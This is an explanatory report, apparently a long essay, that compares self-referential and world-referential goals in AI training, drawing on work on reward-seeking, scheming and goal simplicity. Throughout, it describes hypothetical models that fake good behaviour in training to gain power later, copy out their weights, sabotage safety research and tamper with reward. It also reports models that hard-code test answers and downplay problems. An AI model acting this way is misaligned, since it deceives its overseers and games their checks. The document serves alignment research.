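# The cost to training of goals about the model itself and goals about the world

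## Goals about the model, goals about the world, and what each could cost

Developers make modern AI systems by training neural networks. Software adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, called weights or parameters, until the network's outputs score well on some measure. Training shapes what a network does on the tasks it practises, but researchers disagree about what it will pursue on unfamiliar ones. It might pursue a self-referential goal, which is about the network itself, such as its own score or the survival of its weights. Or it might pursue a world-referential goal, which somebody could describe without mentioning the network, such as software that works, human welfare or paperclips. Much of the disagreement is about how much of a network's capacity each kind of goal takes up, which this report calls the goal's cost, and how far training favours goals that take up little.

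A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs software on its own. Suppose developers train one on a long series of programming tasks. After each task, the training software counts the tests that the agent's code passes, and a second network, the reward model, adds a score for quality. The sum is the agent's reward. This example comes from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay that uses a causal diagram to work out which goals lead a model to act in ways that training reinforces.

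Suppose the agent writes clean, correct programs throughout training. At least five goals would explain this. The agent might simply aim to write working code. It might aim to pass the tests, and write working code because that passes them. It might aim for reward on the present task, which rises with every test it passes. It might aim to keep its weights in use, and write working code because developers keep and deploy models that score well. Or it might aim to fill the distant future with paperclips, the field's stock example of an arbitrary goal. If it understood its position well, it would write working code because it can't make paperclips if its developers discard it.

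The match depends on how accurate the scoring is. When a test contains a mistake, an agent that aims to write working code fails it and loses reward, while one that aims to pass tests writes whatever the test accepts. But where the tests are sound and the reward model is hard to fool, the training record gives no reason to pick one of the five over the others.

Developers could later test an agent's goals by putting it in a sealed container, truthfully telling it that it controls its own reward there, and watching what it does. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls this an honest test. An agent that cares only about reward on the present task should in theory set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers may then refuse to deploy it. An agent that aims to stay in use, or to make paperclips, has reason to leave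 the controls alone.

Researchers call a model a schemer if it performs well in training to gain power for some longer-term goal. A long-term goal gives a model a reason to scheme, while a goal about reward on the present task mostly does not. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that a goal-directed model would scheme if it were somewhat more capable than humans, trained by standard methods, and aware of its situation.

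*The behavioral selection model* defines a motivation for X as a pattern in the network that favours actions it predicts will lead to X. The definition does not require the network to contain a part that looks like a motivation, and it covers drives as small as closing every bracket. Similar goals can also be hard to separate. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin, and argues that this difficulty arises whether one studies behaviour or the network's internal states. The coding agent's five goals are therefore coarse labels, each covering many close variants.

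### The vocabulary of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. To predict well, it has to learn a lot about what exists and how things affect one another. Researchers call this knowledge its world model. The coding agent's world model covers programming languages, paperclips, software companies and, because the text includes machine learning papers, training itself.

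The next stage is reinforcement learning. The agent acts, a grader (in the example, the tests and the reward model together) returns a reward, and an algorithm called gradient descent changes the weights slightly to make whatever led to high reward more likely. The reward here is a number the training software uses to calculate those changes, and the calculation works whether or not the network has any notion of the number.

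An episode is the stretch of actions that share one reward. For the coding agent this is usually one task, but it need not match one transcript. Redwood Research notes that if developers ask the agent afterwards to confess any cheating, and score the confession separately, the confession is its own episode. Developers also can't set an episode's length just by declaring it. Carlsmith describes an agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Developers who call each day an episode might expect the agent always to take its point. Krueger and colleagues tested such a case in 2020. Simple agents trained with one standard method did learn to take the point, but some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, gave the points away almost 90% of the time. Carlsmith therefore defines the episode as only the span over which training actually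 punishes a model for neglecting the consequences.

A short episode does not guarantee a short-sighted goal. If training rewards an agent for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes, the agent can earn exactly the same reward whether its goal is to collect as many coins as possible in those ten minutes or as many as possible ever.

Three of the coding agent's five goals (reward, staying in use and paperclips) produce good behaviour only if the agent has situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is a model and can tell whether it is in training, in a test or working for real users. Without this awareness, an agent that wanted paperclips would see no connection between paperclips and the tests.

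When several goals earn the same reward, something other than reward determines which one the network learns. Evan Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* illustrates this with a network that learns to sort pictures into two classes. In training, one class is always blue with one shape, and the other is always red with a different shape, so sorting by shape and sorting by colour both work perfectly. When the experimenter then swaps the colours, the network sorts by colour every time. This tendency of a training method to produce some solutions over others that score equally well is called inductive bias. Working code, reward and paperclips are likewise goals that fit the coding agent's training equally well.

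The order of learning may matter too. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of how training unfolds. When path dependence is high, whatever the network learns early tends to stay, and small changes in procedure can lead to models that behave differently on new tasks. An agent that learned early in training to care about passing tests might then keep that goal permanently, because it worked well enough that nothing displaced it. When path dependence is low, later training replaces early solutions and separate runs converge, so one can predict the outcome by asking which of the possible final models is simplest. Arguments from the cost of a goal are strongest when path dependence is low. In 2022, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both plausible.

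### What a goal is about, and how it picks out its target

Discussions of self-referential goals often conflate two distinctions. The first is whether a goal is about the model or the world. The second is how the goal identifies its target. An indexical goal does so from the agent's own standpoint, as the words "I", "here" and "this episode" do. An impersonal goal uses a description that would work equally well for anyone. Goals about the model and goals about the world can each be indexical or impersonal, which gives four combinations.

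| | Indexical | Impersonal |
|---|---|---|
| About the model | "I get reward this episode" | "The model called X gets reward" |
| About the world | "The tests in front of me pass" | "There are as many paperclips as possible" |

An agent that is model X might aim at the reward of the model called X. This goal is about the agent itself only because the agent is the model with that name. If it mistakenly believed it was model Y, it would stop caring about the score on its own work and look for ways to help X. An agent that aimed at "my reward" would keep caring about its own score despite the same mistake. A different model could also have the goal that X get reward, much as a supporter can want a football club to win without playing for it.

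The goal "the tests in front of me pass" is about files on a computer, not the model's reward, weights or prospects. But "in front of me" refers to whatever tests the agent currently faces, so the goal applies to a new set of tests when the agent gets a new project. An agent that aimed at the tests of one named project would have nothing to work for once the next task began. Training on thousands of tasks is therefore unlikely to produce such a fixed goal. A goal that fits all of the tasks must either change its target with each one or be broad enough to cover them all, like "as much working code as possible".

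The columns of the table are hard to tell apart in a real model. Researchers studied a model that had learned to cheat its graders, and found that it also sabotaged work on detecting such cheating. Alex Meinke, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, takes this as mild evidence that the model valued reward in a partly impersonal way, because the sabotage would help future instances but not the one carrying it out. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, an essay from March 2026, gives another interpretation that also fits this kind of sabotage, in which the goal is still "my reward" but "my" includes every copy running on the same weights.

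"Me" has no fixed meaning for a language model. It could mean the present episode, all the copies of one set of weights, or every model that shares a brand name. The March 2026 essay suggests that a model's sense of which of these it is may change easily. A self-referential goal is not automatically safe, because an agent that seeks reward for all its copies has a stake in what happens after the episode, and the essay treats such an agent as essentially a schemer.

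### Three parts of the cost

The representational cost of a goal is the number of extra parameters, or bits, that a network needs to hold it, given what the network already represents. This number can usefully be split into what the network needs to represent a concept, to point the goal at that concept, and to locate itself.

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith puts a rough upper limit on how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts about as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes on average no more than 10¹² × 0.01 ÷ 10⁴ = 10⁶ parameters, a millionth of the model. Even these parameters largely don't add to the difference between the two kinds of goal, because a capable model needs the concepts of reward, honesty and tests to understand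 its surroundings, whatever its goal is.

Training must still make one of those concepts the model's goal. Researchers describe this using a pointer, a part of the network that amounts to "go for that" and saves it from storing the concept twice. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi is probably the more complex concept, but once somebody has learned both, it is far from obvious that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more machinery than pursuing pleasure. Carlsmith suspects that any difference is very small.

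Hubinger gives a reason to think that some pointers are harder to specify than others, which is that a pointer has to pick out exactly the right thing. A duckling can identify its mother by the short rule "the first thing I see", but this rule fails if a human is standing over the nest. Each correction makes the rule longer. The coding agent faces a similar problem with reward, which might mean the number that gradient descent uses, a copy of that number in a log file, or the approval of whoever wrote the tests. These nearly always agree, but they would differ if the agent tampered with the log file alone, and the tampering would not be reinforced.

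A network that knows almost everything else may still lack the further ability to locate itself. *Self-awareness taxonomy and eval suite proposal*, written at OpenAI in 2022, separates self-knowledge, which is knowing facts about the model with a certain name, from self-location, which is knowing that this model is me. Its example is an imaginary system called OracleBot, which has read everything about OracleBot and can answer any question about what OracleBot ought to do next. It does not do those things, because nothing connects what it knows about OracleBot to its own conduct. The essay compares its mind to a detailed map with no "you are here" marker. OracleBot is like the amnesiac in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* who reads his own biography in a library without realising it is about him.

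A second imaginary system, GamerFriend, plays video games and chats with the other players. When someone mentions during a game that the company has changed GamerFriend's reward to encourage longer conversations, it immediately becomes more talkative. Unlike OracleBot, GamerFriend connects what it learns about itself to how it acts.

The coding agent's goals differ in how much they require of these three parts. "Get reward this episode" requires all of them in the goal itself. "Maximise paperclips" requires no self-location in the goal, but an agent that pursues paperclips by doing well in training has to know that it is the model in training, so it needs self-location in its beliefs. "Write working code" requires the least, since an agent could do it well with only a dim idea of what it is. Whether the difference matters depends on the job. If the agent needs to locate itself anyway to be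 useful, as an assistant that manages somebody's calendar surely does, then self-location adds little to what it must learn for any goal.

### Two measures of simplicity

A goal "costs less" than another if it is simpler, and there are two usual ways to measure simplicity. Hubinger uses the length of the program needed to reproduce the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language such as Python. This measure is related to Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that makes a machine U print a string x. That length depends on the machine, but for any two general-purpose machines U and V, the lengths differ by at most a constant c that is the same for every x. Theorists commonly ignore c because it does not grow with x.

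Carlsmith is unsure that one can ignore the choice of language when comparing goals. For example, "my reward" is shorter to write in a language with a built-in word for "the agent running this program" than in one without it. If the goals under comparison differ by only a few dozen bits, the choice of language could reverse their ranking.

The other measure is the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Nobody has a precise way to count them, but Carlsmith prefers this measure because a network has a limited number of parameters, and those a goal doesn't use can do other work that earns reward. The measure also includes parameters used outside the goal. A schemer's goal might be very short, but the reasoning that links it to good behaviour in training (do well now, stay in use, act later) takes parameters too. Many arguments about simplicity compare only the goals and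 assume that the rest of the network is the same.

Some writers also call an outcome simple when they mean only that it was likely from the start. Carlsmith gives the example of a murder in a town with a thousand equally plausible suspects, where "the murderer is a man" needs less evidence than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". In that sense, "training favours simple goals" is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict which goals training will produce.

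### Three rival views

Researchers have reached three different conclusions about these costs. Redwood Research has developed the view that reward, or something close to it in the causal chain, is a simple goal that fits all of training without requiring long-term plans. Alex Turner and others reply that reward shapes the network without becoming its goal, and that it instills a collection of drives about the task itself. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a main source for the third view, argues that the simplest goals available are long-term goals about the world, and that a model with such a goal will do well in training for the sake of what it can do afterwards.

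## The case that a goal about reward is the cheapest that fits all of training

The view that training favours a goal about reward rests on the claims that such a goal fits every task and that it takes few of a model's resources to hold. The claim about fit is older, and researchers had worked it out in some detail by 2022.

### Two arguments from 2022

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) studies an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. Cohen explains the problem with an imaginary magic box in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the box, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives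 that number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a ready-made model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions change the number.

An agent's reward might depend on how good the world is, or on whatever number reaches its input. While the equipment works, both hypotheses fit everything the agent sees and predict the same reward after every action. They predict different rewards if somebody holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera that reads the reward, and the reward then matches the card. Because every reward the agent observes arrives through its input, no observation can refute the second hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues argue that, given a few assumptions, an advanced agent therefore has a reason to take control of how its reward reaches it.

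This result is about an agent designed to predict its future reward and pick the actions that raise it. Gradient descent on a language model only strengthens whatever led to high reward, which may or may not produce an agent of the kind in the proof.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (July 2022) started from the training method instead. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with people providing much of the reward. Alex comes to understand its own training very well. Cotra argues that training would then push Alex towards "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the researchers while knowingly disregarding their intentions wherever following them would reduce its reward.

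Playing the training game gets more reward than plain honesty because evaluators make mistakes. Cotra suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have received more reward for keeping this quiet. More thoughtful evaluators would change which mistakes Alex could exploit, but some would remain. Honesty could at best match the training game, and only if training never included a situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would get more reward.

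Cotra's argument is mainly about how Alex behaves and leaves open what Alex wants. Cotra considers it very plausible that Alex would end up with motives other than reward, much as humans evolved under selection for genetic fitness but want companionship, money and prestige.

### From actions to influence in deployment

Inferring a model's goal from its good performance requires comparing the goals that would perform equally well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which Alex Mallen of Redwood Research published in December 2025, provides a framework for this. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the network that affects what the model does. A cleaning robot might have a pattern that amounts to "if there is rubbish in the middle of the picture, grab it". If grabbing rubbish earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuits that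 led to the grabbing. A pattern's influence is how much it changes the model's actions, which researchers could in principle measure by removing the pattern and seeing how much the probabilities of those actions change.

The essay then draws a causal graph of how a pattern's actions in training affect its later influence. For the coding agent, the main path runs as follows:

*actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → paperclips*

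The training algorithm strengthens actions in proportion to the reward that followed them, and so strengthens the patterns that favoured those actions. A pattern that earns high reward in training therefore has more influence on what the model does after deployment.

One can predict how training will treat a motive by finding its target on the graph and asking whether pursuing that target competently would increase the motive's own influence. An agent that wants only to pass the correct tests loses reward on the faulty ones and on the reward model's score, so some other motive could outcompete it. An agent that wants reward avoids this problem because, on this simplified graph, actions affect influence only through reward, so whatever maximises reward also maximises influence.

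Three groups of motives do as well as possible on this graph, or nearly so. A fitness-seeker aims at influence in deployment or at something just before it on the path, such as reward. A schemer aims at something that comes after influence, such as paperclips, and pursues influence as a means. A kludge is a collection of narrower motives that together do as well as possible. In the coding agent, a kludge might combine separate drives to pass correct tests, to pass faulty ones and to write in the style the reward model scores highly.

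Schemers may do slightly worse in training than an agent whose goal is reward. An agent that wants paperclips might copy its weights to an outside computer or deliberately do poor safety research, and either would put its deployment at risk. It might also mistake a trap for a real opportunity and give itself away. An agent with the motives developers intend does worse wherever the scoring is flawed. Developers can narrow that gap by fixing the scoring, or by changing the training instructions to permit whatever the scoring rewards. With the second technique, called inoculation prompting, an agent no longer loses reward by following instructions.

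Performance alone also doesn't determine which motive a model ends up with. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would have earned them more reward, and training cannot reinforce what a model never tries. The essay compares its method to Bayesian inference, which starts with prior probabilities and adjusts them based on evidence. Performance is the evidence, and the prior covers everything else that makes a motive more or less likely, including the inductive bias of training and the habits left over from pretraining. Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges perform about equally well, so which of them is most likely depends on the prior.

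### One goal for every task, and no unused step

Redwood Research gives one reason why the prior might favour fitness-seekers over kludges and another why it might favour them over schemers.

A goal about reward has an advantage over a kludge of narrow drives because it applies in every context. A drive to pass faulty tests can affect behaviour only when there are faulty tests, so training can rarely strengthen it, whereas training can strengthen a drive to get reward on every task. The difference is greatest when the agent meets a new kind of task. Its narrow drives may all fail to produce the right behaviour, but the agent may still know what would score well, and training then strengthens whatever pattern acts on that knowledge. *The behavioral selection model* compares this to the way language models learn general rules of text instead of memorising each document. Every document gives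 the general rules some support, while memorising a passage helps only with that passage.

The comparison only partly supports the case. A reader's comment on the essay pointed out that language models memorise some documents word for word, and that the proportion seems to rise as models get larger. So extra capacity may allow narrow solutions as well as general ones.

A goal that applies everywhere in training may apply badly outside it. A deployed agent working for a customer, for example, may have no grader and no reward. Redwood Research considers it unclear what a reward-seeker would do then. It might always act as though it were still in training. An agent with this habit would score better in training than one that sometimes wrongly concluded that training was over and stopped trying. But training might put only weak pressure on the agent to form this habit if it seldom gave the agent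 strong grounds for that mistake.

Reward-seekers and schemers can both have one goal for every context, since "as many paperclips as possible" covers every context too. The argument that training favours reward-seekers over schemers depends instead on the reasoning that connects the goal to good behaviour. A schemer needs some computation that amounts to "get reward because it serves the long-term goal, and stop if it no longer does". It never has reason to stop during training, so the part of the network that would recognise such a reason contributes nothing to the score. Redwood Research suggests that this part might gradually disappear or never form, which would leave an agent that seeks reward for its own sake.

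Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how it affected the output, so it would not directly cause this atrophy in a part of the network that affected nothing. One possible cause is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so that only those that training keeps reinforcing stay large. Another is later learning that happens to reuse the idle weights. How quickly either would erase a schemer's reservations is an empirical question, and the argument includes no estimate.

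Schemers may also be slower. Before starting a task, a schemer that wants paperclips, for example, has to work out that power would help it make them, that being deployed would give it power, that getting high reward would lead to deployment, and that passing the tests would earn reward. A reward-seeker needs only the last step. The extra steps matter because a language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in sequence before producing the next piece of text. It can write out longer reasoning, but some developers penalise length.

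A model that seeks reward directly may need only slightly less reasoning than a schemer. A schemer that has concluded it should do well in training doesn't have to work this out again for every task, and can mostly rely on the same quick habits as any other agent. There are also far more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, which on some views makes schemers more likely regardless of their speed.

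### Reward, return and staying in use

Reward is only one of the goals that fit this argument, and Redwood Research does not think it is the most likely. The term "reward-seeker" covers agents that aim at the number the training software uses, at the score the reward model would give, or at doing well by the training criteria. Three of the possible goals need to be distinguished because they refer to different things and lead to different behaviour.

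An agent that seeks reward on the episode might aim at the number that gradient descent uses. If it found a bug that let it overwrite that number, it would use the bug even if the tests then failed and the log file showed a low score.

An agent that seeks return on the action has a narrower aim. Some forms of reinforcement learning give rewards at several points in a task. The basic algorithm then strengthens each action according to the rewards from that point onwards, and gives less weight to later ones. This sum is called the return:

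Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. Suppose an agent takes three actions, receives rewards of 5, 0 and 10, and γ is 0.9. The return on the first action is 5 + 0 + 8.1 = 13.1. The return on the second is 0 + 9 = 9, and the return on the third is 10. The reward of 5 doesn't count towards the second and third actions, because it came before them.

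Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of the episode. If γ is 1, the return on every action equals that reward, so an agent that seeks reward behaves the same as one that seeks return, and training favours neither. When their behaviour differs, training favours the agent that seeks return, because the algorithm uses return to strengthen actions. In the causal graph, return lies between reward and influence.

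An agent's actions do not always conflict when their returns differ. With ordinary discounting, later rewards count toward the returns of both the current action and the next, so an agent maximizing the return of one has no reason to stop itself from doing the same for the other. Other details of the algorithm, such as limits that apply to each action separately, can cause conflicts. Redwood Research also thinks this goal is less plausible when a single action is only a piece of a word, because that leaves little room to reason about it. But the agent would not have to reason afresh each time if its habits tended to raise the return.

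An agent that seeks influence in deployment wants to be the one doing the work once the model is in use, and it will give up reward for that. Quirks in training can favour such an agent. For example, PPO, a common training algorithm, limits how far one update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%. Beyond that limit, a higher return does not strengthen the action any further. An agent that took large risks for an exceptionally high return would therefore gain less influence than one that aimed at influence directly. The same quirk might instead produce an agent that seeks return only until it is high enough.

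Influence-seekers could also develop from schemers. If a schemer wanted to stay in use for the sake of paperclips and lost the connection between the two, it would want only to stay in use. But the atrophy argument also works against influence-seekers. During reinforcement learning, an agent gains influence by scoring well, so its readiness to gain influence by other means would go unused and might atrophy too. The developers' tests before deployment could preserve that readiness, but they would do the same for a schemer's. Redwood Research accepts that atrophy alone therefore gives no reason to expect influence-seekers rather than schemers.

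| Goal | Target | What fixes the target | Is the target in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | The reward for the present set of actions | "This episode" | No |
| Return on the action | The discounted rewards from the present action onwards | "This action" | No |
| Influence in deployment | The effect of a cognitive pattern on what the deployed model does | "This pattern" | Yes |

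All three goals are self-referential, but only the goal of influence is about something in the model's weights. That influence belongs to one pattern within the weights, whereas *The behavioral selection model* uses "AI" to mean the whole set. An agent could seek reward or return without knowing that it had weights. It would still need to tell which episode or action was its own, and the cost of this to training depends on what the agent takes itself to be.

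Redwood Research does not expect real models to have any of these goals in pure form. Its May 2026 report, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, noted that current models write the expected answers to tests into their code, train on the data meant for testing and play down problems in their work, all to score well. The report describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. This does not show that reward is the goal, because the same behaviour could come from a kludge that includes a drive to make tests pass by any means.

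### A worked example with 40 environments

An example with invented numbers gives an idea of how much a single goal might save. Suppose developers train an agent in 40 environments, each a different kind of task with its own scoring rule, and the agent already has about a million concepts. Picking out one concept takes log₂(1,000,000) bits, or about 20.

A kludge with one drive for each of the 40 environments needs 40 pointers of 20 bits each, or 800 bits. It also needs a condition specifying when each drive applies. If each condition is one of the agent's concepts, such as "this is a spreadsheet task", the conditions take another 800 bits, for a total of 1,600. A reward-seeker needs one 20-bit pointer and no conditions. If the developers add another environment, the kludge grows by 40 bits and the reward-seeker's goal stays the same.

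The pointer to reward may need a few more bits than this, since "reward" can mean several things. Choosing among three meanings takes less than 2 bits once the agent has a concept for each, but specifying whose reward it is may take more.

The kludge's goals are 80 times as long as the reward-seeker's, but both are tiny compared with a large model's capacity. At 16 bits per parameter, 100 parameters could in principle hold 1,600 bits, and large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. The difference of 1,580 bits would overwhelmingly favor the reward-seeker if training worked like a prior that halves a goal's probability for each extra bit, but it might not matter at all if training is only loosely sensitive to length.

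The comparison also changes if environments share scoring rules. *The behavioral selection model* acknowledges that developers might use only a handful of reward functions, and one drive for each would then be enough. If four rules cover all 40 environments, and a single concept marks where each applies, the kludge needs only 4 × 40 = 160 bits.

The goal "do what the developers intended" is a more serious rival. It also uses a single pointer, takes about 20 bits and covers all 40 environments, but it fits training less well if the scoring departs from the developers' intentions. Suppose this happens in six environments. To earn full reward there, the agent needs six exceptions. Each takes 40 bits for a pointer and a condition, so the total is 20 + 6 × 40 = 260 bits, while the reward-seeker still needs 20. If the scoring were perfect in every environment, both goals would fit equally well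 with the same number of bits, and the calculation would give no reason to expect a reward-seeker.

So the case for reward as the cheapest goal depends on the scoring being flawed and on training being thorough enough for the agent to find the flaws. An agent that never discovers it could earn more in those six environments doesn't need the exceptions and can keep the intended goal at 20 bits.

### The cost that moves into computation

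The reward-seeker's goal is short partly because it doesn't specify what to do. An agent with a drive to make a spreadsheet's totals match can start correcting it at once. A reward-seeker first has to work out how the grader will judge the spreadsheet, and then what to change. It has to do something like this on every task, and the extra computation partly offsets the advantage of needing fewer parameters.

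The same feature makes reward-seekers quick to adapt. Redwood Research argues that when developers change the scoring, a fitness-seeker mainly has to update its beliefs about what earns reward, and can then reason its way to the new behaviour. It may need only a few examples, or even just a description of the new scoring that it trusts. A kludge would have to develop a new drive. On a familiar task with fixed scoring, however, this flexibility helps little and the reasoning still takes time.

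The agent could avoid the repeated reasoning by storing its conclusions, such as "in spreadsheet tasks, the grader compares the totals". But each stored conclusion, like a drive, needs a pointer to what the grader rewards and a condition for when it applies. In the invented example, conclusions for all 40 environments would take 1,600 bits, and the pointer to reward would bring the total to 1,620. A reward-seeker that stored every conclusion would need slightly more parameters than the kludge.

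There is therefore a saving only to the extent that the agent can work out what the grader will reward from knowledge it has for other reasons. A model pretrained on text about accounting can already predict fairly well how people check spreadsheets. It will have learned much less about a peculiar scoring rule used only in one company's training software, and would have to store that rule or infer it again from clues in each task.

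A practical reward-seeker would probably rely on stored habits for most tasks and reason about reward when something looked unfamiliar. On familiar tasks, it would then behave like a kludge. Its behavior would differ only when it noticed that a habit no longer led to reward and overrode it.

Selection for speed therefore favours a goal about reward over scheming, but it makes that goal less likely to beat kludges. If training favours agents that skip the step from paperclips to reward, it should also favour agents that skip the step from reward to passing tests, and *The behavioral selection model* acknowledges that speed might favour kludges over both. A goal about reward is most likely to be selected when the tasks are too varied for stored habits to cover and the model has room to reason before it acts. A model that must answer immediately, on tasks it has practised thousands of times,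 gains little from a goal that requires working out what the grader will reward.

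## The case that training builds goals about the task and not about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) examines how a network acquires a goal during training, and concludes that reinforcement learning mostly instils goals about the task. The comparison of a reward-seeker with a kludge in 40 environments leaves this process out, because it covers only which of the two is shorter once both are finished.

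*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of both scheming and reward-seeking, breaks Cotra's story about Alex into stages. Training reinforces the actions that earn Alex high reward, and Alex therefore learns the goal of maximising reward. Turner agrees that training reinforces these actions but rejects the inference that Alex will learn this goal as a result.

Turner uses "reward optimiser" for an agent that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. Such a coding agent would overwrite its score and leave the program broken rather than fix the program and get no score. Redwood Research uses "reward-seeker" more loosely, so some of the apparent disagreement is about definitions.

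### How reward changes a network

Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the training software changes the weights θ after an episode by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise that probability fastest. The step size α is a small number that the developers choose. The reward R scales how far the weights move and reverses the direction if it is negative, but the formula does not give R to the network as an input.

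Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates this point for people who think of reward as a treat. The usual analogy is a dog that learns to sit because its owner gives it a biscuit each time. Ringer thinks training a model is more like asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. This eventually produces dogs that sit on command, though none has ever had a biscuit. Reward similarly selects among possible networks, and the selected network may not want reward.

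Early in reinforcement learning, the coding agent might see a failing test, read the error message, find the function it names and change a line, which makes the test pass. The update would then make those actions more likely in similar situations by adjusting the parts of the network that produced them, which dealt with error messages and functions. After thousands of tasks, the agent would have many such habits, which together amount to a drive to make the tests pass. It would never have needed to think "passing this test will raise my reward". It might even have known that this was true, much as somebody can know that eating releases dopamine and still eat because the pizza looks good.

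Turner considers the objection that the agent might have thought about reward early on, and that training would then have reinforced that thought. Turner replies with the example of an agent that learns to put away rubbish in a blue room. This agent might equally have thought "if I put this away, the wall will be blue", but nobody expects it to end up caring about blue walls. Many things are true each time an agent succeeds, so one needs a reason to single out reward.

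It is less clear how strictly to take this. Turner's essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this as a general claim, and now writes that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Updates can also create new connections. If the network is predicting reward while it edits a file, an update can link the prediction to the editing, even if the prediction did not influence the edit. Turner accepts that this can happen but considers it only one of many ways the agent's values could develop.

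Ringer's claim that the model never sees its reward also needs qualifying. Some designs feed a reward value to the network as an input. More commonly, an agent sees much of what determines its reward, as the coding agent does when it runs the tests itself. Even a model that never sees its reward might form goals about it, since people form goals about things they will never observe, such as how others will remember them after they die.

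### Why an early drive tends to stay

A toy calculation shows why the order of events could matter so much. Suppose the agent chooses between program A, which passes the tests and earns a reward of 1, and program B, which fails them and earns 0. Two weights affect the choice. The weight w₁ multiplies the agent's prediction of which program will pass the tests, and w₂ multiplies its prediction of which will get more reward. If both predictions favour A, the probability of choosing A is

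p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ + w₂))

With a step size of 1, the REINFORCE formula raises the weight of each active prediction by 1 − p each time the agent chooses A.

At first both weights are 0, so p is 0.5. Suppose the agent predicts test results but doesn't think about reward. Its first success raises w₁ by 0.5 and leaves w₂ at 0. After enough successes w₁ reaches 4, and the agent chooses A about 98.2% of the time. If it then starts to predict reward too, each further success raises w₂ by only 0.018, about 1/28 of w₁'s first increase. The agent already gets nearly all the available reward by acting on its drive to pass tests, so little is left to reinforce a new drive that leads to the same actions.

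Turner and others call this gradient starvation. In the discussion below his essay, Turner gives the example of an agent with a fixed habit of grabbing and licking any lollipop it sees. The agent already takes the rewarded action, so training does almost nothing to build a desire for reward that would lead to the same action.

In experiments, some small networks that classify accurately by one rule never switch to a better one, even if it is simpler. Others first memorise their training examples and switch to a general rule much later, mostly when weight decay penalises large weights. An early drive can therefore last a long time and still be replaced later.

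In this calculation, the agent comes to care more about tests than reward only because its prediction about tests was active first. If it had also been predicting reward from the start, both weights would have received identical updates, and the finished agent would have cared about tests and reward equally.

### Speed and reliability

Habits have other advantages besides forming early. An agent that habitually reruns the tests after every edit doesn't need a theory of how the grader works, so a mistaken theory can't mislead it. Suppose such habits earn full reward on 98% of familiar tasks. An agent that instead works out each time what the grader will accept, and is right 95% of the time, would earn less reward. Paul Christiano disputes much of Turner's essay but grants that a complicated mix of heuristics may be faster or simpler than a policy that represents reward explicitly.

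However, a reader commenting on *The behavioral selection model* points out that slowness can count against a cognitive pattern only if it lowers reward. If developers penalise long reasoning, every sentence an agent uses to predict the grader reduces its reward. If they let it think for an hour without penalty, the habits are still more reliable but mostly lose their speed advantage. The pressure towards speed therefore depends on how developers score a task and is not inherent to neural networks.

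### Flawed scoring and the dispute about search

So far the two drives have led to the same program. Christiano's main objection, like Cotra's argument, is that they lead to different behavior on tasks with flawed scoring, and that gradient descent should then select the drive for reward. Lukas Finnveden adds that the flaws needn't be rare, dramatic opportunities such as seizing control of the reward, because almost any task that people rate has small flaws in its scoring.

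The toy agent shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that on a new task program A passes every test, while program B fails one but has reassuring comments that the reward model overrates, so B earns a reward of 1 and A earns 0. With w₁ at 4 and w₂ at 0, the agent chooses B only 1.8% of the time. When it does, w₁ falls by 0.982 and w₂ rises by 0.982, which is 55 times as much as an ordinary success would now raise w₂. The next time such a task comes up, the agent chooses B nearly 12% of the time. Its behaviour on ordinary tasks hasn't changed, because the two weights still add up to 4.

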